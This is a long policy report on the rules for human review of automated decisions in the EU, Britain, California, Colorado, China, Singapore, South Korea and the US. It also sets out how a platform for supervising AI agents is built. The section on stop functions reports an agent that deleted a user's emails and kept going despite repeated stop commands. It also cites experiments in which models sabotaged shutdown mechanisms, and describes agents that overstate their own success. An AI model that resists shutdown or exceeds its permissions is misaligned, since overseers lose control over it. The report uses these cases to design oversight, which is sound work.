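The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to turn such rulings into practical advice. The consultation draft of its guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), draws on court decisions, scientific literature and its staff's experience, and quotes a complaint that precedents are scarce. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version of July 2025 requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The clerk cannot see those factors. If an applicant's income fell because of parental leave that has since ended, and the agent missed this, the clerk's screen would not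 show it.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, sets out the most detailed test. It expects the reviewer to understand the system's logic and limits, to take account of the data behind the decision, and to be able to change the outcome. The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either. The review must take place before the firm applies the decision, and the firm should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

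The ICO's example of real involvement is a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in record and then issues a warning for lateness. A manager could do that properly in a minute because the record is short and the question is simple, so a speed of sixty an hour does not by itself prove that a review is inadequate. It is too fast here because the clerk would need to open three months of bank statements to disagree with the agent, and there is no time to do so. The four reversals in 8,400 also suggest that the clerk is not really involved, although an excellent agent might also produce very few.

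### Britain: automate, but answer for it

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, which Britain inherited from the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. They took effect on 5 February 2026. They do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

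The UK no longer has a general prohibition on fully automated decisions. A British lender may refuse people without any human involvement if it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Whether the clerk is meaningfully involved therefore matters less than in the EU. If the clerk is not, the refusals can still be lawful, but the lender must give every refused applicant these safeguards.

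A stricter rule applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, and a lender's agent could trigger it by accident. Bank statements show payments to clinics, churches and trade unions. An agent that reads whole statements may take in these payments, whereas an older scoring formula used only the fields its designers chose. If the processing behind a refusal includes such data, the lender may leave the decision to the agent only with the applicant's explicit consent, or with a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. The lender could remove those payments before the agent sees the statements, which is probably easier than proving that the agent ignored them.

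Some automatic outcomes fall outside the rules. The ICO's draft says that a system does not make a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a human set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A lender might argue that its fixed income threshold is such a rule, but that argument looks weak once an agent has to judge which deposits count as income.

The government can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision that went through the clerk with the button would clearly not count as entirely automated.

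The ICO has not finished its guidance on automated decisions. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), its 13 November report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency completed rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

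To meet the definition of human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions is not using automated decision-making technology under these rules, so it does not have to give notice beforehand, offer a chance to opt out or explain how the technology reached the result.

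The clerk probably has the authority, and a morning's training could cover how to interpret the output. But confirming a two-line summary is hard to describe as analysing it together with other relevant information. The lender would then have to let applicants opt out of the technology, or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An opt-out involves a person before the decision is made, but only for applicants who know to ask, while an appeal involves one only afterwards.

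California's rules list lending as a significant decision, but they may not cover an ordinary lender's own application files. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs privacy at financial institutions, and much of what a lender collects from loan applicants falls under that act.

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026 and applicable from 1 January 2027, provides for human review of an adverse decision where that is "commercially reasonable". The state's 2024 AI act had required an appeal with human review where "technically feasible". That condition excused very little, because almost any lender can have a person reread an application. The new condition lets a lender argue that review costs too much. Reviewing an application for a mortgage equivalent to €200,000 is plainly worth an hour of an employee's time.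 The lender will say that a $300 loan doesn't justify the expense, but the people who apply for such loans are often those whom a mistaken refusal would hurt most.

The 2024 act covered systems that were a substantial factor in a decision, so it would still have applied to the lender if a clerk confirmed the decision. Whether the new act applies also appears to depend on the system's influence on the decision. If so, the clerk's confirmation would do little to exempt the lender.

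### Platform workers

The EU Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who work through digital labour platforms, whether or not they are employees. It does not cover loans, but it would apply in full if the clerk worked for a delivery platform and confirmed sixty account suspensions an hour.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This requirement has no exception for contract or consent. The platform must also give its supervisors the competence, training and authority to override the system, and it may not punish them for doing so. That protection is unusual, and it would help the clerk, since an employee with a target of sixty an hour takes a risk by slowing down to disagree.

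Afterwards, the worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer the review request in writing within two weeks. These rights cover decisions that an automated system took *or supported*, so adding people to the process does not remove the platform's duties. If the directive had applied to the Uber drivers, they could have demanded reasons for the closures without first proving that the team in Kraków was a formality.

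The differences between the five regimes are easier to see side by side.

| Law | Person before the decision? | Person afterwards, on request? | Does adding a person end the duties? | The clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under an exception | Yes, if the involvement is real | Probably a rubber stamp, so the lender needs an exception |
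| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Only for some decisions that use sensitive data | Yes | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Probably fails, but refusals stay lawful with safeguards |
| California | Only if the applicant opts out | If the lender offers an appeal in place of the opt-out | Yes, if the reviewer meets all three conditions | Probably fails, though financial data may be exempt |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable | Apparently not | Changes little |
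| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for suspending or closing accounts and similar harm | Yes | No | Outside the directive for loans; hard to defend for suspensions |

The AI Act's Article 14, by contrast, would apply to a high-risk lending system with or without the clerk.

### Does the way out encourage token review?

In the EU, Britain and California, the special duties on automated decisions do not apply to a firm if a human is sufficiently involved. Critics think this encourages firms to hire the cheapest human who might meet the requirement, and labour costs support their view. If the clerk costs €20 an hour, a one-minute confirmation of a refusal costs 33 cents, while a twenty-minute review of the statements costs €6.67. A lender that can persuade its regulator to accept the confirmation spends the smaller amount and still avoids having to provide explanations and appeals.

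The applicant may then be worse off than if the lender had openly automated the whole decision. No human considered her case, and because the lender says one did, she also does not get the rights that come with an automated decision.

This dispute shaped California's rules. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by supplying a key factor. Business groups objected that this would cover ordinary software. The agency dropped the phrase in 2025 despite protests from labour and privacy groups, who warned that companies would add a nominal human to the process and declare themselves exempt.

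There is some evidence that weak review is common. The ICO spoke to more than thirty employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. In the draft impact assessment for its guidance, the ICO (2026) also cites evidence of inconsistent practice. But neither finding shows that the legal exemption is the cause, since employers who buy a tool to save time would be tempted to skim its output under any law.

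Defenders of the exemption can argue that it rewards lenders whose staff read every file. These lenders give applicants a human judgment before any harm is done, which is better than an appeal that most people will never make. If the law imposed the same duties on them as on lenders with no staff, neither would have a reason to employ careful reviewers. The law firm Keystone Law tells British employers that they can either accept that the process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that a human plays a real part. On paper, the clerk's token review does not qualify for the exemption, because all these definitions exclude it.

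Nobody outside the lender can see whether the review was genuine or token, and a refused applicant gets the same letter either way. To find out, she would have to suspect that the clerk was a formality, complain, and wait for a regulator or court to demand the records, as the Uber drivers did over several years. Because discovery is so unlikely, a definition that excludes token review does little to discourage it. The exemption would be much easier to defend if firms had to show, before using it, how long their reviewers spend on a case, what they can see and how often they disagree with the system. The ICO's advice to record each reviewer's role goes some way towards this, but it is still a draft.

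Removing the exemption, as the Platform Work Directive does, would not end token review, because a clerk could satisfy a rule that a human must take the decision just by pressing a button. But a driver whose account the clerk closes can still demand reasons and a review without having to prove anything about the clerk.

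## What do China, Singapore, South Korea and the United States ask for?

In 2026 China and Singapore each published a document specifically for AI agents. Both documents address which of an agent's actions need a person's consent, a question the EU AI Act leaves open, but neither is a law. South Korea has a statute that requires human supervision of some AI systems, though the government has barely begun to enforce it. The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to supervise their agents.

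### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates China's internet, published the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents jointly with the country's economic planning agency and its industry ministry. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration explains that agents' autonomy and wide permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The government also wants people to use agents, and its 2027 target is an adoption rate above 70% for agents, new smart devices and similar products.

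According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the sixth of the document's 38 points calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what the agent does by itself and the final say over it. The agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised.

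The Opinions give no examples of any of the three. They also don't say what counts as authorisation. A user could approve each payment as it comes up or agree once, when installing the app, that the agent may make payments, but only the first puts a human in the loop. The final say is similarly vague. A user can easily overrule an agent's choice of hotel before it books the room, but afterwards she depends on the hotel's cancellation terms.

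The user is also often not the person affected. If a lender's agent refuses a loan, the user is presumably the lender, so the user's final say does not help the applicant. She would have to rely on other law, mainly Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law. It lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means.

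For "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Opinions call for the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators to determine where agents may be used, and to apply measures such as filing (registration with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, they rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. They do not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents in finance, medicine, government approvals, the courts and public security. Most of these measures control which agents reach the market rather than who supervises them in use. The Opinions separately call for stronger joint review by people and machines to intercept and block harmful actions.

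### How much of the Chinese text binds

Very little of it binds a company directly. The translated text contains no penalties or starting date. Half of its 38 points describe uses of agents that the government wants to promote, from manufacturing to health care. Many of the others call for further work, such as researching regulations, drafting standards or developing security tools. Even the filing and recall measures for sensitive sectors have to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator would probably need another legal basis to impose them. Asked what would happen next, the Cyberspace Administration's official said the authorities would improve supporting policies. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a state news agency report republished on the government's website, calls the document "implementation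 guidelines".

English translations can make the text look stricter than it is. In the Geopolitechs version, efforts "shall adhere" to safety and controllability. Sinocism, which prints the Chinese original beside its translation, uses "we will adhere". The Chinese sentence begins with the verb for "adhere to" and has no word for "shall".

Some commentary nevertheless describes the Opinions as enforceable from July 2026. The most likely explanation is that it confuses them with China's measures on humanlike AI services. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that those measures would take effect on 15 July, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised agents in their chatbots as the date approached. Zhao, a lawyer, then grouped the measures with the Opinions and new ethics guidelines as developments of July 2026 in *China's new AI rules*, although the Opinions date from May.

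The Opinions may still lead to binding rules. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation. But the follow-up so far has had little to do with human approval. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national standard for connecting agents and giving them identities. In November, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a self-regulatory convention of the kind the Opinions encourage. The eight measures listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) include better internal oversight, but none specifies an action that a person must approve.

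### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026 and revised in May, is much more practical. It is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA, which wrote the framework, advises companies to limit an agent's powers before they decide who will supervise it. The agent should have only the tools and data it needs, follow a set procedure where the task allows, and be easy to take offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding system over instructions in a prompt. An agent with access to a payment tool may use it even if it has been told not to.

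Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, applies this to the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The director therefore makes one decision a month instead of approving every salary, but a mistake within the limits could still go through.

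For the actions that remain, IMDA suggests four grounds for an approval gate:

- The stakes are high, as with changes to sensitive data or final decisions in health care.
- The action is irreversible, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment.
- The agent behaves unusually, for instance by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user has asked to be consulted, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

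Unusual behaviour is probably the hardest of these to turn into a working gate, because the company first has to know what behaviour is normal.

The framework also deals with people who approve without looking. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for risky actions the company can require a written reason. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. It also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from others'. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should block the action by default. A bank that followed this advice could not let its hardship agent send a refusal just because nobody objected within ten minutes.

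People may consider approval requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but more actions then go ahead without anyone being asked. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last indefinitely within a project. An engineer who approves a command may therefore be approving its later use in circumstances she hasn't thought about. Tencent monitors for suspicious variations of the command and asks again when it finds one, but this works only if the monitor recognises them. IMDA's account of CodeBuddy gives no figures on how many harmful commands the monitor or the engineers have stopped.

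### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to buy a printer that works with her laptop, for no more than $200. The agent compares prices, puts a $179 printer in the basket and pays. Neither document classifies these exact steps, so the table shows a plausible reading of both documents.

| Step | Chinese class | Singaporean checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare prices | The agent may act alone | None, since the agent only reads |
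| Fill the basket | The agent may act alone if it adds only what she asked for | None, unless the choice is unusual |
| Pay | Needs the user's authorisation | Approval, since IMDA counts payments as irreversible |

The payment is harder to classify. Under the Chinese text, her original instruction might already authorise a payment of $179, but not one of $209. A stricter regulator could insist that she confirm at the checkout. The Opinions promote the use of agents for online shopping and bill payment, which suggests that their drafters did not mean to reserve every payment for the user. A decision to take out store credit to buy the printer would more plausibly be reserved for her.

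IMDA's framework can be read two ways too. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes an arrangement in which the agent asks for approval only when a payment is above a set amount. A spending limit seems enough for a printer she can return, but she should probably see the details of a non-refundable flight before the agent pays for it.

Even then, approval protects her only if the request contains the right information. A screen that shows "$179" and a confirm button lets her check the price but not whether the printer works with her laptop. If the agent chose an incompatible printer, it would have made that mistake while comparing products, when neither document would normally require a person to be involved.

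### South Korea's suspended duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, legally requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas the Act lists, such as health care, transport, hiring and loan screening. An agent that refuses loans could qualify, but the shopping agent probably would not. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the rules for these systems in Articles 33 to 35. Under Article 34, businesses that offer high-impact AI, or services that use it, must provide for people to manage and supervise it. They must also have a risk management plan, measures to explain the system's results and protect users, and records of what they have done.

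Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Korean Act itself does not list what the supervisor must be able to do. It is also unclear who must appoint one. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says the Act covers both developers and deployers that offer such AI. But *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a Korean news report from November, describes criticism that it is unclear how duties are divided between businesses. The same critics find the procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims inadequate for accidents caused by an AI system acting by itself, which is a serious gap for agents in particular.

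Many companies do not know whether the supervision duty applies to them. The South Korean government's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, according to 조's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). The largest share reported, 212, concerned transparency, but the test for high-impact AI was also still causing confusion. Amendments that took effect in July dealt with other matters, including public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable users, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

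The penalties are weak, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley, lists disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the violations subject to fines. A company that appoints no supervisor would therefore normally be fined only if it ignored an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT to appoint one.

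For now, even this is mostly suspended. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reports that the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes documents in which the ministry seeks an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

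Deferring the investigations probably matters more than deferring the fines. A large company can easily afford $20,000, but an inspection could reveal that it has no supervisor, or one without authority. With inspections limited to serious cases, the ministry is likely to discover this only after the harm that the supervisor was supposed to prevent. Korea has good reasons to give companies time, since many cannot yet tell whether the rules cover them, but it could have suspended the fines and continued to inspect.

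### The United States

No general federal statute requires an American company to have a person supervise its AI agents. Financial regulators and other sector authorities apply their own rules, and states such as Colorado and California regulate some automated decisions. An agent's purchase can be binding even if no one approves it at checkout. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

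The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but does not regulate companies, does much of the US federal work on agents. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity.

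All of this is voluntary, though NIST's standards could become binding if a customer wrote them into a contract or a regulator adopted them. The initiative is mainly about whether agents can work together securely, but it also bears on supervision. If an agent has its own identity and narrowly defined permissions, a company can trace its actions and withdraw its access. However, a standard for identifying the shopping agent would not determine whether the woman has to approve the $179 payment.

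The federal government has set stricter rules for itself. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, including human oversight and the ability to intervene. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These rules would cover an AI agent that helps a federal agency decide who receives benefits, but not the same agent used by a private insurer.

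The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a private company still takes a legal risk if it advertises human review of every decision and does not provide it. This risk does not apply to a company that makes no promises about supervision.

### Who supervises, when, and with what sanction

| Country | Who must supervise? | When? | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
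| China | The user has the final say; the Opinions do not assign a supervisor | Before reserved decisions and those that need authorisation | None in the Opinions; other laws may apply |
| Singapore | The organisation that deploys the agent, as voluntary advice | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with monitoring throughout | None for ignoring the framework; ordinary liability for harm |
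| South Korea | Businesses that offer high-impact AI or services using it | The Act sets no particular moment | Corrective orders, then fines up to 30 million won; mostly deferred |
| United States | Federal agencies for high-impact AI; no general duty for companies | Depends on the agency's use | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |

Singapore's advice could indirectly gain some legal force. If an agent emptied a customer's account because its deployer had set no spending limit and no approval gate, the customer's lawyer could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A court would not have to accept that argument, but the deployer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

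## What does a supervision platform consist of?

A supervision platform is the software, staff and procedures through which people watch, approve, correct and stop agents. It needs staff as well as software because an approval gate or a stop button works only if somebody builds it and somebody else has the job of using it. Companies assemble these platforms differently, but following one action through a fairly complete platform helps show what each part does.

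Suppose an electricity supplier uses an agent to handle billing. The agent reads meter data, corrects bills, pays refunds and writes to customers, and it can cut off a home's supply through the smart meter. It carries out 40,000 actions a day. One morning it concludes that somebody misread a customer's meter in March and proposes a refund of €640.

### The permission check

No money has moved yet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a language model only produces a request, which a conventional program has to carry out. The platform controls that program, so it can block the refund whatever the model writes.

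The platform first checks whether the agent is allowed to pay this refund. Ideally, the agent never holds the passwords and digital keys for the payment system, so someone who tricks the agent cannot make it reveal them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian that keeps these credentials, checks that the agent has permission for the request, and carries out the operation itself.

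*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways to narrow an agent's permissions: limiting the tools it can see, the steps at which it may use them, the details of each call, the amount of data it gets back, and the authority it can pass to a helper agent. The billing agent might have the payment tool only while a dispute is open, and then be able to pay only the bank account on the customer's file, up to €1,000. Such limits are worthwhile because, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a more powerful tool than the job needs.

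Checking actions one at a time can miss harm caused by a series of permitted actions. *Article 14 at runtime*, a forum post by the developer of an oversight tool, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action is ordinary, but together they could send a database's contents to someone else and delete them from the database.

Some platforms therefore take the agent's earlier steps into account. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a guard that asks for approval before an agent that has read data contacts an outside destination not on an approved list. In replays of 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified, the guard would have held that action for approval every time. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes something, would have held it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless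 runs, the guard raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the guard might work less well against other kinds of attack.

### Sorting by risk

The refund is within the agent's permissions, so the platform must either process it at once or hold it for a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent runs by itself until a risk signal, such as low confidence, halts it. The signal can come from a fixed rule, the agent itself or a second AI model.

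A fixed rule might hold every refund above €500. Staff can read and test it, and nothing the agent writes can change it. But it covers only the cases its writers thought of. It holds the €640 refund even if the misreading is obvious, but lets through a €480 refund to the wrong person. It also lets through two payments of €320, unless it adds up payments to the same customer. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats any action it does not recognise as irreversible, which is cautious but gives reviewers extra work every time the company adds a tool.

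The agent's own stated confidence is a more flexible trigger for review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the point at which an agent should hand a case to a person. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *w* the cost of a wrong action and *r* the cost of a review. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, so the agent should ask for a review when that exceeds *r*, which happens when *p* is below 1 − *r*/*w*. If a review costs €2 and a wrong refund costs €50, the agent should ask when it is less than 96% sure. If a wrongful disconnection costs €5,000, the threshold is 99.96%, and the supplier might as well send every disconnection to a person. The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right, which is optimistic.

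It also needs an accurate value for *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and content moderation, and found that they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. The models also differed greatly in how readily they escalated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once its accuracy was above about 53%, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. Newer models will have different thresholds, but a company that replaces its agent's model could still see the number of escalations suddenly double or halve.

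Agents are no better at judging finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one agent predicted that it had succeeded 77% of the time but actually succeeded 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that stated confidence is useful for ranking cases, though not as a probability. The supplier could therefore send people the 5% of cases with the lowest stated confidence without assuming that the percentages are accurate.

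Training can improve the ranking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on recorded tasks in three simulated environments. Before training, the model's confidence was barely better than chance at telling steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones. After training, it gave the step from the successful run higher confidence in 68% to 85% of comparisons between the two kinds of step.

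A second AI model can read the proposed refund and score its risk. It may detect things that no rule mentions, such as a customer's letter that refers to medical equipment at home. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, warns that an AI judge can make the same errors as the system it judges. If both models misread the same meter note, the second model's score gives only false reassurance.

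An AI scorer may also flag too much. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested one on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. The scorer caught every dangerous action only at a setting that also flagged nearly every safe one. The study was small, and the independent researcher who ran it alone also decided which actions counted as dangerous. Ordinary billing work would contain far more easy cases.

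It probably makes sense to use a fixed rule to require human review of actions known to have serious consequences, and to use confidence scores or a second model to select further cases from the rest. These methods could then add reviews but never cancel one that the rule requires.

### The reviewer's screen

The refund is above €500, so it waits at an approval gate. A platform can let the reviewer change an action as well as approve or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents product offers both a confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person can change the details or add context before the action goes ahead. With the second option, a reviewer who sees that the agent swapped two digits can correct the amount to €460 and pay it without sending the case back.

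The reviewer needs the recipient, the amount and the meter readings themselves. The order they appear in on the screen may matter too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes two screens with identical facts, one a chronological log and the other organized around the combined effect of the agent's steps. If the agent changed the customer's bank details ten minutes ago and is now about to pay €640 into the new account, those two entries could be a page apart in a long log.

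A better interface does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a design that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the user study, the design helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Users are also already in the habit of approving requests. The vendor of one coding agent reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

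An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If the request waits until the afternoon, a colleague may already have credited the €640 by hand. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handover.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the supplier's sorting sends 5% of the agent's 40,000 daily actions to people, who spend three minutes on each. That is 2,000 cases and 100 hours of review a day. If each person can review for six hours a day, the supplier needs 17 reviewers. Reviewing every action would take 2,000 hours a day and 334 reviewers, so the agent would save very little labour.

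The three minutes per case affect the number of reviewers as much as the 5% does. If a proper check means opening the meter history and phoning the customer, eight minutes may be more realistic, and the same 2,000 cases would need 45 reviewers. A supplier that keeps only 17 can still get 2,000 decisions a day, but the reviewers will have less evidence for each one. Running the service seven days a week with staff who work five raises the original 17 to 24, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

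The workload can also rise far above its average on some days. If a faulty batch of meter data pushes the share of escalated actions to 20%, the team has 400 hours of work and about 100 hours of capacity. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When cases exceed it, the platform slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more people. Without such a limit, the easiest response for reviewers is to spend less time on each case.

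Turan's simulation suggests that sending more cases to people can make a system less safe. Turan assumed a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when 64% of actions went to review. Turan chose this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in real people, so the percentages are not a reliable basis for staffing decisions. The supplier still has good reason to remove pointless requests from the queue.

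### Live alerts and the stop function

Live alerts are for problems that show up only across many cases, such as refunds in one town tripling within an hour, all of them below €500. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the software coordinating the agents call in a person when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating costs. What counts as unusual may depend on the season, since billing disputes are probably more common in January than in June.

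The person who gets the alert also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent obeying a chat message. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory, began deleting emails, and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue could not stop it from her phone and, according to PC Gamer, had to run to the computer that hosted it.

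The case is another reason to keep the stop function out of the agent's reach, perhaps by having it cancel the agent's credentials. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. These tests were contrived, and Perez notes that nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A company might reasonably let many employees pause an agent but only a few restart it.

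Even a working button may stop less than it appears to. Perez lists six places to halt an agent:

| Where someone halts the agent | What may continue or go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The model | Instructions it has already issued may still take effect |
| The connection to a tool | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
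| The servers running the model | The program keeps running, with its tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Existing export controls govern who buys them, not how they run |
| The power supply | The logs may be damaged, and outside effects remain |

The supplier probably controls only the tool connections and the program's server, because another company runs the model. Reid and colleagues warn that helper agents can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. They recommend that a shutdown reach every helper agent and that each have a time limit.

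The message on the screen may also be wrong. In a test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the user interrupted a 30-second command. The software immediately reported the command as aborted, but it ran to the end in all three attempts.

### What a safe halt means in the middle of a task

Suppose someone stops the billing agent after it has sent the €640 refund to the bank but before it has corrected the bill. The customer gets her refund, but her bill still includes that amount. If the supplier simply restarts the agent, it may find the uncorrected bill and refund her again.

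The AI Act leaves the provider to decide what a safe state is. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where trained staff follow a set sequence because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the accident they want to prevent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes a similar sequence. The agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels anything queued, saves a record of where it was, reports its status, and does not resume until someone clears it.

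For the supplier, this would mean a list of half-finished cases, with this customer's payment marked as sent and her bill as uncorrected, so that an employee can finish the correction by hand. Open approval requests should close too, or a reviewer might approve a payment after the halt and it would go ahead anyway. Somebody still has to answer customers while the agent is off, particularly those whose electricity it has just disconnected.

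### Reversing completed actions

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for truly undoing an action: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A corrected bill meets all three if the customer has not yet seen it. The refund fails the second condition once the money reaches her account, because the supplier cannot take the money back on its own.

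The remaining option is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. The supplier could add the €640 to the customer's next bill, though she may have spent the money by then. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions can be compensated for, and requiring explicit authorisation for the rest.

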